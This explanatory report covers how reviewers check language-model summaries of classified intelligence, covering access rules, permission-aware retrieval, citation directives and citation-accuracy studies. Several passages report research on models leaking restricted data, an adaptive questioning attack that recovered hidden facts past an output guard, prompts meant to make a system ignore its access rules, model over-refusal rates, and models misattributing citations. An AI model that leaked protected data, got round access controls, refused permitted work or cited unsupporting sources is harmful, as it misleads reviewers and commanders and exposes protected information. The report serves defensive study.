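# Checking language model claims when classification and need-to-know restrict access to the sources

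## How classification limits what a reviewer can open

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use language models to condense large numbers of reports into short summaries. Each factual claim in a summary should rest on a source report, which is the original intelligence report, message or document that holds the information. Before anyone uses the summary, a reviewer has to accept, correct or reject it. The obvious way to check a claim is to compare it with its source report. On a classified network, however, the reviewer may lack permission to open the report, or may have permission but no time to reach the computer that holds it.

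*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon already uses commercial frontier models, the most capable ones that companies sell, on both classified and unclassified systems. American officials wrote most of the access rules described below between 2008 and 2013, with human summarizers in mind, so applying them to a model's text takes some inference. Public evidence on how intelligence staff check their sources is mostly American or British, and much of it predates language models.

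### Levels, need-to-know and compartments

The United States classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and NATO's run from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, so allied documents carry similar but not identical labels.

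A reviewer's clearance alone does not determine which reports the reviewer may open. A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. Under the order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person "requires access to specific classified information" to do authorized government work. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who works on Baltic shipping therefore has no general right to read Top Secret reports on Korean missiles.

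Agencies restrict some material further by placing it in compartments, which are open only to people formally admitted to them. The main American system covers Sensitive Compartmented Information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, defines this in *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) as intelligence "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes" that must stay within formal access control systems. Admission requires a formal authorization and an "indoctrination", a briefing on the compartment and its rules, according to the glossary in ODNI's *ICS 2008-700-1*. The White House order also allows special access programs, which work on the same principle. Officials may create one only when a law requires it, or when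 the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary criteria for access would not protect it. The order limits these programs to a "reasonably small" number of people, so few people can review a report that draws on them.

Some of these barriers are mistakes. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the Pentagon's outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications, "trapping vital data in stovepipes". *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the memo and the trial it began, in which an AI-based Air Force system will help classify information. An earlier government notice about that system listed high error rates and frequent over-classification among the faults of current practice. The executive order encourages "authorized holders", people who already meet the conditions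 for access, to challenge markings they think are wrong, but a reviewer who lacks access because of a wrong marking will have trouble recognizing the mistake.

### Originator control

By default, an American agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency without asking the one that produced it, provided the new recipients meet the conditions for access. But if a report is marked ORCON (originator control), the agency that produced it must approve any distribution beyond the original one.

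ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, limits an analytic product that incorporates originator-controlled information "in whole or in part" to the source report's authorized recipients until the originator approves more. A model's summary would seem to be such a product, so one sentence drawn from an originator-controlled report can restrict the audience for a whole page. Recipients may share the material within their own organization and with their headquarters, so a supervisor in the analyst's own agency usually needs no further approval, though need-to-know still applies. Sharing it with a reviewer at a different agency usually requires the originator's approval. An ODNI specification for the software that enforces the marking also requires "NPEs", non-person entities such as computer programs, to receive permission before they can retrieve or distribute the data.

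The originator has three days to review a request for permission and can extend that, generally to no more than seven. For time-critical requests, such as those tied to a military operation, the limit is 24 hours. If a request involves an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland and cannot wait eight hours, a separate emergency procedure applies, and an agency head may disclose information to people who would otherwise be ineligible to receive it. The originator has to justify a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. These are only the written deadlines, and they may change, because the whole body of policy is under review, according to a notice on the archived index page for ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance*.

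A person can lawfully read a claim and still be unable to open the report behind it, partly because agencies mark documents portion by portion. The White House order requires anyone who summarizes classified information to carry the source's markings into the new document, but a Top Secret report can contain a Secret paragraph. If an analyst puts the content of that paragraph into a Secret summary, readers with Secret clearances can see the claim but not the report. Originators also write tearlines, which are versions of a report at a lower classification that can go to more readers. The ODNI guidance directs them to do so when they use the originator-control marking, to separate the substance of the intelligence from details of how they got it. Both practices are meant to let more people read intelligence, but they leave some of those readers unable to check it against the original.

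### Separate networks

The American government keeps information at different classification levels on separate computer networks. SIPRNet carries material up to Secret. JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented material. The Dispatch explained that people could traditionally reach JWICS only from desktop computers on physically separate cables inside specially secured rooms. Staff in the National Security Agency's operations center in 2006 had a switch for moving between four networks: two unclassified, one Secret, and one for Top Secret and compartmented information. The separation keeps a mistake or intrusion on one network from exposing information on another.

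A reviewer reading a summary on the Secret network cannot click through to a report on the Top Secret one. Even with every necessary permission, the reviewer may have to go to another room or building, log in and search for the report again. AI tools have the same boundaries. Vincent found that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ from one Pentagon workspace to another. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, is for work with controlled unclassified information, which needs protection but falls below the classified levels. Its users are not allowed to paste in a Secret report and ask whether a summary matches it.

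### Who reviews the text

The analyst who prompted the model is normally the first reviewer. The analyst chose the question, often knows the subject, and may be able to open many of the reports used in the answer. A supervisor then reads the draft for sense and judgment, usually with less time for each claim. If the text will leave the office, a releasing officer decides whether it may go and in what form, and that decision can depend more on the text's markings than on its accuracy. A commander, whose decision can have the largest consequences in the chain, may see only the final version. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026 the US military began planning a response to a false report, made with AI, about a Chinese ship.

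An allied officer may have the least access of any reviewer. Release to foreign governments has its own directive and approvals, so the officer may receive a text written for release and never see the reports behind it.

The White House order requires whoever applies classification markings to a summary to be identifiable on it, by name and position or by a personal identifier, and to list the source materials if there are several. Since the order assigns this duty to "persons", a human being presumably remains answerable for the markings on a model's summary. The duty concerns only classification, so an analyst could fulfil it and still pass on false statements.

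### How a summary goes wrong

When a user asks for a summary, a search program compares the request with an index of stored documents and picks out the passages that match best. With permission-aware retrieval, it picks only from documents that the user is authorized to see. The software puts those passages into the model's input with an instruction to summarize them. The model then generates its text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the passages, the instruction, the text so far and patterns learned in training. The passages strongly influence the result, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that every sentence matches one of them.

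Four kinds of error matter for a reviewer. Suppose a source report records only that a port official heard two trucks might leave on Tuesday. If a summary adds a cargo of explosives that appears in no report, it contains an invented claim. If the explosives appear in a different report but the summary cites the port official's report for them, the claim is credited to the wrong report. "Two trucks left on Tuesday" is a distorted claim because it turns hearsay about a possible departure into an event. If another report records that the owner cancelled the trip and the summary leaves this out, the error is an omission.

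These errors differ in how much a reviewer has to read to find them. A reviewer can find a distortion by opening the one report cited. If the summary credits a claim to the wrong report, the reviewer will find only that the claim is missing from that report, and has to look elsewhere to learn whether anything supports it. To establish that a claim is invented, the reviewer has to read everything the model received, because any unread passage might contain it. Omissions are harder still to find. The missing fact may be in a document that the summary never cites or that the search program failed to retrieve, so a reviewer could confirm every sentence in the summary without coming across it.

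A claim is faithful if it matches the content of its source report, but a faithful claim can still be false. The port official may have lied or misheard, in which case a faithful summary repeats the falsehood. Conversely, the claim "two trucks left on Tuesday" is unfaithful to the report even if two trucks did leave. By opening the source report, a reviewer can determine whether a claim is faithful. The report may also contain clues about its own truth, such as a note that the official has been wrong before, but to judge whether it is true, the reviewer needs to know how the source got the information and what other evidence there is.

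### When a reviewer can check a claim directly

A reviewer can check a claim directly only if they are allowed to open every report it rests on and have time to retrieve those reports before the decision is due, including any time spent walking to another terminal. To open a report, the reviewer needs clearance, need-to-know, admission to any compartment and any approval the originator requires. Whether a claim can be checked directly therefore depends on the reviewer and the deadline as much as on the claim. An analyst may be able to check a sentence directly at noon, even if nobody at the headquarters that receives it an hour later can do so.

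Here is a constructed example. A model's summary contains the claim that a patrol boat which left port on May 3 was carrying anti-ship missiles. The claim rests on three reports:

| Source report | What it contributes | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Item in a local newspaper | The boat left port on May 3 | Open internet |
| Secret report from an observer | The crew loaded long crates onto the boat the night before | Secret network |
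| Top Secret compartmented report, originator-controlled | The crates held anti-ship missiles | Top Secret network |

The reviewer is a duty officer at a naval headquarters. She has a Secret clearance, a need-to-know about this boat, and four hours before her commander must decide whether to move a ship out of range. She is allowed to read the claim because the originating agency approved a Secret wording of the missile detail for her headquarters. She finds the newspaper item in a minute and the Secret report in ten, and both match the summary.

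The reviewer cannot open the compartmented report because she lacks the clearance, has not been admitted to the compartment, and has a terminal that does not connect to the network holding the report. A time-critical request to the originator could take 24 hours, and the originator's approval alone would not give her a clearance. So she cannot check the claim directly, even though she has confirmed two of the three reports behind it. Those two establish that a boat sailed with crates aboard, but not what the crates held.

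A colleague who has been admitted to the compartment and already has the originator's approval works twenty minutes away, beside a Top Secret terminal. He can check the claim directly within the four hours, but he couldn't if the commander had to decide in fifteen minutes. If he opened the report and found the missiles mentioned in it, he would show that the claim was faithful to its sources, but the compartmented source could still be wrong about what was in the crates.

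## How a model's access to reports comes to differ from its reviewer's

The duty officer in the patrol-boat example could not open the source report for the claim about missiles, so a person or program with wider access must have used that report earlier. When a language model writes the summary, search software selects the reports for it to summarize. The software may apply the analyst's permissions or those of an account with access to far more reports. If developers have also trained the model on classified reports, some of its claims may come from material that the search did not retrieve.

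### Permission-aware retrieval step by step

Before anyone asks a question, software loads the reports, cuts them into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a program find text with a similar meaning. It also labels each passage with details such as its classification level, its compartment and the countries that may receive it. The choice of label affects what a reviewer can see. If the software gives every passage the marking of the whole report, a user with a Secret clearance never sees a Secret paragraph in a Top Secret report. If it uses the paragraph's own marking, the user gets the passage but still cannot open the report around it.

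When a user sends a question, the system confirms who they are and looks up their clearance, compartments, nationality, and organization. Need-to-know is harder to look up, because it depends on an official's judgment about a particular person and task. Software can only approximate it with something like the user's unit or assigned project.

The search then has to satisfy two conditions at once. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the set of documents it should return as

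$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\text{ and }\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where *D* is the whole collection, *q* the question, *u* the user, *θ* a cutoff for relevance and *P* the access policy. Ordinary search tests only the first condition, so a forbidden report that closely matches the question goes to the top of the list. After the search, the software puts the permitted passages into the model's input, the model writes, and a program or a person marks the output.

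Arceo and Narsing tested the filter on 300 invented documents divided equally among a finance, an engineering and a legal department. They sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's material. The filter reduced the share of queries that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. It also let nothing through in response to 90 prompts written to trick the system into ignoring its rules, because the database applied the policy regardless of the prompt. The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, also eliminated leakage between groups in a collection of 50,000 documents by enforcing permissions inside the database.

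Filtering after the search can lose passages the user is permitted to see. The search returns a fixed number of best matches, and the software then removes the forbidden ones without replacing them with permitted passages that ranked just below the cutoff. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, this late filter leaked nothing, but it lost more of the permitted passages as the collection grew. Recall, here the share of relevant passages that reached the top five results, was 1.000 with 100 passages in the collection, 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss.

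Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, judge late filtering more harshly, citing Namboothiri's result that it exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing, by contrast, found no leakage. The results may conflict because the two systems differ in what else can read the passages before the check. Either way, the evidence favors filtering early.

Even an early filter depends on correct labels. Arceo and Narsing assume that whoever loads a document labels its owner correctly and that the label never changes. Liu and colleagues report that one group of defenses stayed vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were randomly corrupted. Sensitivity can also be hard to judge. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained to recognize questions that would give away a Korean carmaker's secrets. On a test set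 that included questions without telltale project names, the filter caught 74% of the sensitive questions and a human expert caught 76%. These rates may not carry over to intelligence reports, since the questions were commercial. Labeling a report too low lets it reach people who should not have it, and labeling it too high keeps it out of summaries that should have included it.

### Three arrangements

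The simplest arrangement limits the model's search to reports the user is permitted to open. The analyst who asked the question can then open every report behind the answer, at least if the labels cover whole reports and the analyst's access has not changed since. But when the summary goes to a supervisor without access to one of the analyst's compartments, or to an ally without access to most of them, that reader receives claims whose sources they cannot open.

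In a second arrangement, the service has wider access than its user. An agency might want this so that an answer can take account of everything the agency knows while disclosing only what the user may read. A person who writes a tearline does something similar. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "protected knowledge" as knowledge that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what the policy permits. With such a service, the model's access differs from its reviewer's from the start, because even the analyst who typed the question may be unable to open some of the sources.

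The danger is that the model's output will reveal more than the policy allows. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its input, which is why they filter before the model receives the text. Experiments that rely on models to observe the limits support their caution:

- *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a small trial in which models turned questions into database queries while respecting limits on which rows each role could see. DeepSeek-Coder broke the rules in 50.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%. Claude's over-refusal rate was higher, though, at 9.9% against 0.9%.
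- In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), one trained classifier wrongly granted 18% of unauthorized requests, and a small Gemma model trained to answer or refuse according to the user's role wrongly granted 50%.
- The filter in *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to screen text by role. According to Liu and colleagues, it scored below a simple fixed filter.

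*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found the same trade-off that the database trial suggests, in that models that leaked less tended to refuse too much. Newer models may do better, but even a low error rate allows some leaks, while a filter using correct labels allowed none in the tests above.

Screening the output afterward does not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues added a guard that removed stretches of text matching a protected document from a model's answers. Copying of long passages fell to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, each adapted to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B, because it could state them in other words.

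In a third arrangement, an agency fine-tunes the model on reports from several levels or compartments, which means training it further on those documents. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters, so filtering its searches later cannot remove what it has learned. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) therefore proposes that people may use the model only if they are authorized to see every document in the fine-tuning data. If an agency trained a model on ten compartments, only people admitted to all ten could use it. Reviewers face a larger difficulty, because a claim may come from training rather than from a retrieved passage, and then even a reviewer with every clearance would have no particular report to open.

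Any of the three could in principle run with the commercial models now on American classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on these networks. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles information up to Secret and Level 7 handles more highly restricted data. The agreements establish which companies may supply models, but not which models staff are using.

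Vincent reported in September 2026 that users of the Maven Smart System, the military's Palantir-built platform for combining intelligence and operational data, had access to ChatGPT and Grok. A senior Pentagon official estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, with the rest due to follow by the end of the month. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

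### One summary, three readers

In this hypothetical example, an analyst asks a model to summarize activity at a foreign port. The model searches only the reports the analyst is permitted to see, and its summary contains 20 claims, each based on one report. The analyst passes the summary to a supervisor in the same agency, who has it released to an officer in an allied navy. The agencies that produced the reports have approved wording that lets all three people read every claim. The table shows how many claims each person could check by opening the source report.

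| What the claims rest on | Claims | Analyst | Supervisor | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items and public records | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Secret reports already shared with the ally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Secret reports not shared with the ally | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Originator-controlled reports held by the agency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reports in a compartment that only the analyst belongs to | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
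| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **17** | **9** |

The supervisor can open the two originator-controlled reports because they stay within the agency. The compartment reduces the supervisor's count to 17. The ally can check fewer than half of the claims, although the analyst could check all of them in the same text.

Now suppose the analyst does not belong to the compartment. A search limited to the analyst's permissions would produce a summary of 17 claims, all of which the analyst could check. A service with wider access would still produce 20, of which the analyst could check 17. If the model had been trained on mixed material and two of those 17 came from that training, the analyst could check only 15, and no reader could check those two by following a citation. Wider access can therefore make a summary more complete while reducing the share of it that its first reader can check.

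### When the filter removes a contradicting report

Limiting the search to the analyst's permissions makes more of the summary checkable, but it can leave out a report that would have changed the answer. Suppose one of the 20 claims is that a tanker is in port for engine repairs, and a Secret report supports it. A second report, in another compartment that neither the analyst nor the supervisor can access, records that the repairs are a cover and the crew is loading weapons. The filter removes the second report before the model receives anything. The analyst and the supervisor each open the Secret report and confirm that it supports the claim, even though the summary is badly misleading.

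An analyst working without a model would also have missed the compartmented report, so the filter did not create this limit on what the analyst could know. But an analyst who searches by hand chooses which collections to search and may remember which ones are closed. A model's polished summary of "reporting on the port" gives less indication that anything is missing.

The system could give notice that it had withheld a report, but the notice would disclose that a report about the tanker exists. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with questions that span permitted and forbidden business data, recommends applying access rules before users see even the names of possible matches. American intelligence rules also exempt some material from "discovery", meaning that unauthorized staff may not learn that it exists. Technical separation does not always keep such facts hidden. In *Isolation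 Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) studied systems that keep groups of documents apart by transforming their embeddings. Even when these systems blocked forbidden retrieval, the stored embeddings could reveal which access group a document belonged to.

A filter applied after the search can cause the same failure even when the analyst is entitled to read the contradicting report. Forbidden passages fill the search results and leave no room for the permitted report, and the software then removes those passages. This version is easier to fix because the analyst could find the missing report with a separate search, but only if something prompted them to look.

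It is less clear how much all this harms the finished answers. Arceo and Narsing measured which passages the search found, not the quality of what the model wrote from them. In another of their tests, filtering raised the share of relevant passages among the top five results from 0.200 to 0.433, because it removed similar documents belonging to other groups. Liu and colleagues cite a privacy defense that dropped passages according to their similarity to the question. It reduced copying, but a score for overlap with reference answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13. That defense did not check permissions, so the drop shows only that withholding relevant text can make answers much worse. Neither result shows how often the lost text would have contradicted the answer.

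### Marking and tracing the output

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the marking rules for models in American intelligence agencies. Each agency's chief AI officer must determine whether a model has a "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If the model has that potential, staff give its output the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all that data, though they may apply different markings if established classification guidance warrants it. If the model has no such potential, staff mark its output as they would comparable text written without AI.

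The first rule is most restrictive for a model trained on mixed material. If such a model had absorbed Top Secret compartmented reports, all 20 claims about the port would initially carry that marking, including the four from public sources. The supervisor, who is outside the compartment, could not read any of them until someone authorized a lower marking. Reviewers could also no longer use the markings to judge how sensitive each claim's source is. A service that searches widely but keeps nothing after each request might avoid this, depending on how the agency judges its potential to reveal what it has handled.

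To justify a lower marking, staff must know which report each claim came from. The directive requires agencies to maintain traceability between a model's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and to carry forward the handling rules on the data "as appropriate and feasible". With retrieval, the software can record every passage it puts into the model's input. That record narrows the search for a source, but it does not show which passage, if any, supports a given sentence. A claim that came from training may have no such record.

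A summary sometimes needs a higher marking than any of its sources because facts can reveal more together than they do separately. This is called classification by compilation. Suppose three Secret reports mention a friendly unit's fuel purchases, its cancelled leave and a pier it has rented. A summary that combines them could expose a planned operation that the government classifies as Top Secret. Software that copied the highest marking among the sources would mark the summary too low, as Secret. The directive tells classifiers to consider compilation. Language models make the problem more likely because, as *Contextual Candour* (2026) points out, they can produce conclusions that appear verbatim in no source. Compilation can also reverse the usual gap in access, since a supervisor with a Secret clearance could open all three reports but not be allowed to read the summary that combines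 them.

The directive also requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the intelligence community's analytic standards, including Directive 206's requirements for citing sources. With some exceptions, agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. A Defense Department tool can fall outside the directive if it serves no intelligence purpose and does not run on an intelligence network. Where the directive applies, it keeps the exemptions from discovery in force, so an agency can follow its sourcing rules and still leave the tanker's second report out of the summary and its citations.

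## What a citation still tells a reader who cannot open the source

A reader who cannot open a source report can often still read the citation to it. American intelligence analysts write citations under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, issued in 2015 and usually called Directive 206. These citations are meant to help readers with access find the sources and to help all readers judge how good the sources are. The directive covers designated types of analysis that an agency has reviewed and sent outside the agency. A model's summary that never leaves the analyst's screen probably falls outside the directive, and may have whatever citations the software produces.

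### The parts of a citation

Analysts must add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, wherever the text cites a source directly or a judgment, estimate or confidence level depends on one. Each endnote includes:

- the classification of the endnote itself
- the agency, author or owner the information came from
- an unambiguous identifier for finding the report
- the title, the date and any page number
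- the classification of the information taken from the report, and of the report as a whole
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already has one

If a citation gives the classification of both the report and the part cited, a reader with a Secret clearance can tell when a claim came from a Secret part of a Top Secret report, and could ask for that part alone.

A source descriptor is a short note on the quality of one source. It can cover the source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. Analysts who cite an intelligence report must take the descriptor from that report. If they change it substantially, they must note the change and explain why. A reader who cannot open the report therefore gets something close to the originator's assessment of the source.

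The directive also "strongly" encourages a source summary statement, which assesses all the sources together. It should identify the reports that matter most to the main judgments and any that corroborate or conflict with one another. A reader who can't open any of the sources may have no other way to learn that they disagree. The directive and ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) both tell analysts to avoid exhaustive lists, so the endnotes are not a complete record of what the analyst read. Analysts may list background reading separately from the sources their judgments depend on. Software that prints every retrieved passage as a citation would mix the two.

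Each citation should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. Suppose one agency reports that a boat is carrying missiles and a second agency repeats this in its weekly digest. A summary that cites both appears to have two independent sources, and a reader who can open neither is unlikely to notice that the digest only repeats the first report. A model can easily make this mistake because the digest's wording may match the user's question better than the original report's does.

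### One endnote, downgraded twice

When staff prepare a version of a product at a lower classification, its endnotes must fit that level. Directive 206 lets them omit endnote elements as long as a reader can still find the source on a system authorized to hold it. An endnote may contain only a standard intelligence-community identifier, because these identifiers are unclassified and releasable. Staff can remove the sourcing altogether if necessary, and they must remove it before public release. In a crisis, an agency may also send out a product first and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days.

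The table below shows an invented endnote for the missile claim in the patrol-boat example. For this illustration, the originating agency has approved each form of the endnote for the people who will read it, and readers of the full form have Top Secret clearances but no access to the compartment.

| Form | Endnote | What the reader can test | What the reader cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Top Secret. Agency A, report 0417-883, "Missile cargo at Pier 4", May 4, page 2. Information: Top Secret. Report: Top Secret, compartmented, originator-controlled. Source has an accurate record; saw the cargo papers but not the cargo. | Whether the report exists; whether its originator, date and subject fit the claim; whether the source's stated reliability and access justify the wording | Whether page 2 supports the claim |
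| Reduced | Secret. Agency A, report 0417-883, May 4. Source has an accurate record (descriptor shortened to protect the source). | Whether the report exists, if a catalogue the reader can search lists it; whether its originator and date fit; whether its stated reliability justifies the wording | Whether the report is about this cargo; how the source knew; whether the report supports the claim |
| Identifier only | 0417-883 | Whether the report exists, under the same condition | Originator, date, subject, reliability and support |

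The duty officer at the naval headquarters, who has a Secret clearance, would see the reduced form of the citation. The date and originator can give her a reason to doubt the claim, but they cannot confirm it. An observer saw the crew load the crates on May 2, so a report dated April 20 could at most describe a plan to load missiles. The report's actual date, May 4, fits the claim, but any other report Agency A issued that day would have the same date and originator.

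Shortening the descriptor also changes how strong the evidence looks. Readers of the full form learn that the source saw only paperwork, which is a good reason to write "probably carrying missiles". The duty officer, who has less access, learns only that the source has been accurate before. This gives her more reason to be confident than readers of the full form have, though the analyst is not at fault.

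If a reader looks up the identifier and finds a matching record, she knows that the report exists and that she can request access under Directive 501, which governs the discovery of intelligence and requests for it. Finding no record tells her much less. The model may have invented or miscopied the identifier, but the report may also be listed only on the Top Secret network or be exempt from discovery.

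### What a tearline adds

A tearline gives a reader without access a text to compare with the claim. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, issued in 2012 as Directive 209, requires a tearline's facts and judgments to be consistent with the original report. Writers may leave out details of sources and operations, as well as other information such as compartmented material and covert action. The directive requires tearlines for originator-controlled reports that contain threat information, but exempts some products, such as the president's daily brief.

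The duty officer can also check the model's summary against the Secret wording that the originating agency approved for her headquarters. Suppose that wording is "the cargo probably included anti-ship missiles", but the summary reads "carrying anti-ship missiles". She can see, without opening the compartmented report, that the summary left out "probably". If the two texts agreed, she would know that the claim matched what the originator had chosen to release. The originator might still have omitted a reason for doubt, such as that the source saw only paperwork, because few people at the port handle those papers and the detail could identify the source.

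Some tearlines also include a rating of the source. If a report contains unevaluated threat information that identifies particular Americans, domestic targets, US locations or methods of attack, its tearline must be unclassified and indicate the source's credibility. The writer uses "undetermined" when there is too little information to judge, and "potentially credible" when the agency has some basis for believing the source. The directive does not require these labels on other tearlines. Readers of those other tearlines may not get endnotes either, because Directive 206 places the endnotes between the full report and the tearline, and detaching the tearline leaves them behind.

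A recipient can request a tearline for a report that lacks one, or for details that an existing tearline omits. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. A request is urgent only if it involves an imminent or immediate threat to the United States or its people. If the information itself concerns an imminent threat, the originator must meet the requester's deadline.

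The requester may also propose the wording, subject to the originator's approval. A reviewer could therefore submit the model's sentence exactly as written. Approval would show that the originating agency had accepted the sentence, and a refusal would have to include a justification. But the approving official might pay more attention to what the sentence reveals than to whether it is accurate.

### Citing the model as a source

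Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on December 2, 2024, includes instructions for citing generative AI. ODNI issued it nearly ten years after Directive 206. The standard covers publicly and commercially available information and intelligence based on it. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public.

According to a Pangea Research guide for people who work with open sources, the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose quality the reader needs to judge. The guide compares a model's training data to a human source's access, and the model's accuracy rate to a human source's reliability. Analysts should document details such as the model version, the settings and the prompt, because changing any of them can change the answer. If a data provider did not create the data it supplies, the citation should identify the original owner, where the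 data is hosted and any changes made to it. Chris Rasmussen, an open-source adviser at ODNI, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts could now cite an AI system's answers, inferences or scores and "how they were determined".

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can learn from this how the analyst obtained the text, but would have to consult the magazine to check whether a sentence about Beijing is right. Running the prompt again might not even reproduce the sentence, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

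When a language model summarizes classified reports, the analyst should cite both the model and the reports. An analyst who cited only "agency chatbot, version 3" and a prompt would give the reader no report to look up, and would not meet Directive 206's requirement to cite the most original source. If the question in the prompt were classified, the analyst might also have to remove it from the version that goes to readers with lower clearances.

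Directive 206 also requires agencies to keep a record, usually for at least a year, of cited sources that they do not store systematically. One of its examples is a chat transcript. This presumably means a chat between people, but the rule seems to cover a cited conversation with a model too.

### When a model writes the endnote

Software can copy an endnote's identifier, date and descriptor from the record of the retrieved report, or the model can generate them as part of its text. Copying is safer. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt reference details while processing the search results.

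*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews research in which models citing real scientific papers got the title right most often and the digital identifier least often. Downgrading an intelligence citation tends to remove the title and keep the identifier. If a model wrote the endnote itself, readers of the most reduced version could be left with the part the model was most likely to get wrong.

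Errors in a descriptor would be harder to notice. A model told to shorten "saw the cargo papers but not the cargo" might produce "has access to the cargo", and a reader could not detect the change from the endnote. The model might also invent a plausible descriptor for a report that has none. Software that copied the originator's descriptor word for word would avoid both errors, although a person would still have to approve a shorter version for a lower classification. The citation tests described below did not measure whether descriptors were accurate.

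### How often model citations hold up

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the citations in answers from commercial AI search engines. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts. Newer systems rarely cite a source that does not exist, but they still cite many that do not support the claim.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured separately whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claim. Three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, used ten biomedical search tools to answer research questions that scientists have not settled. They produced 4,863 citations, of which about 35, or 0.7%, had identifiers that matched no record. Another run of GLM-5.1 then compared the title and abstract of each of 4,649 real sources with the claim. It rated 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially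 supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it.

In one case a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct, so a reader who already knew it would have had no reason to suspect the citation.

The share of unsupported claims depends on the judge. It was 10.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and people without medical expertise who checked a small sample also flagged fewer citations than the main judge. But a check of 149 citations against the full papers gave 16.1%, so reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated the estimate. Jeong also found no detectable link between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. A reviewer who confirms a summary's claims from open sources therefore cannot assume its citations to closed reports are equally good.

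Other tests found a similar gap with web sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write long research reports, retrieving each cited page and comparing it with the text. For the leading models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but factual accuracy ranged from 39% to 77%. Models did better on 100 PhD-level research tasks in a test by Du and colleagues (2025), according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. The same review describes a 2026 test based on 100 requests from users of Perplexity, a search company, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so their figures cannot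 show whether models improved over time.

All of these tests used scientific papers or web pages. On a classified network, a model usually has to retrieve reports from a closed collection, which should make invented citations even rarer. Matching each claim to the right report could be harder, because an agency may hold dozens of similar reports about the same port. *Beyond fabrication* describes a comparable problem in checking papers written by AI research agents. Thousands of experiment records can contain the same number for different quantities, and the hard part is finding the record a claim refers to.

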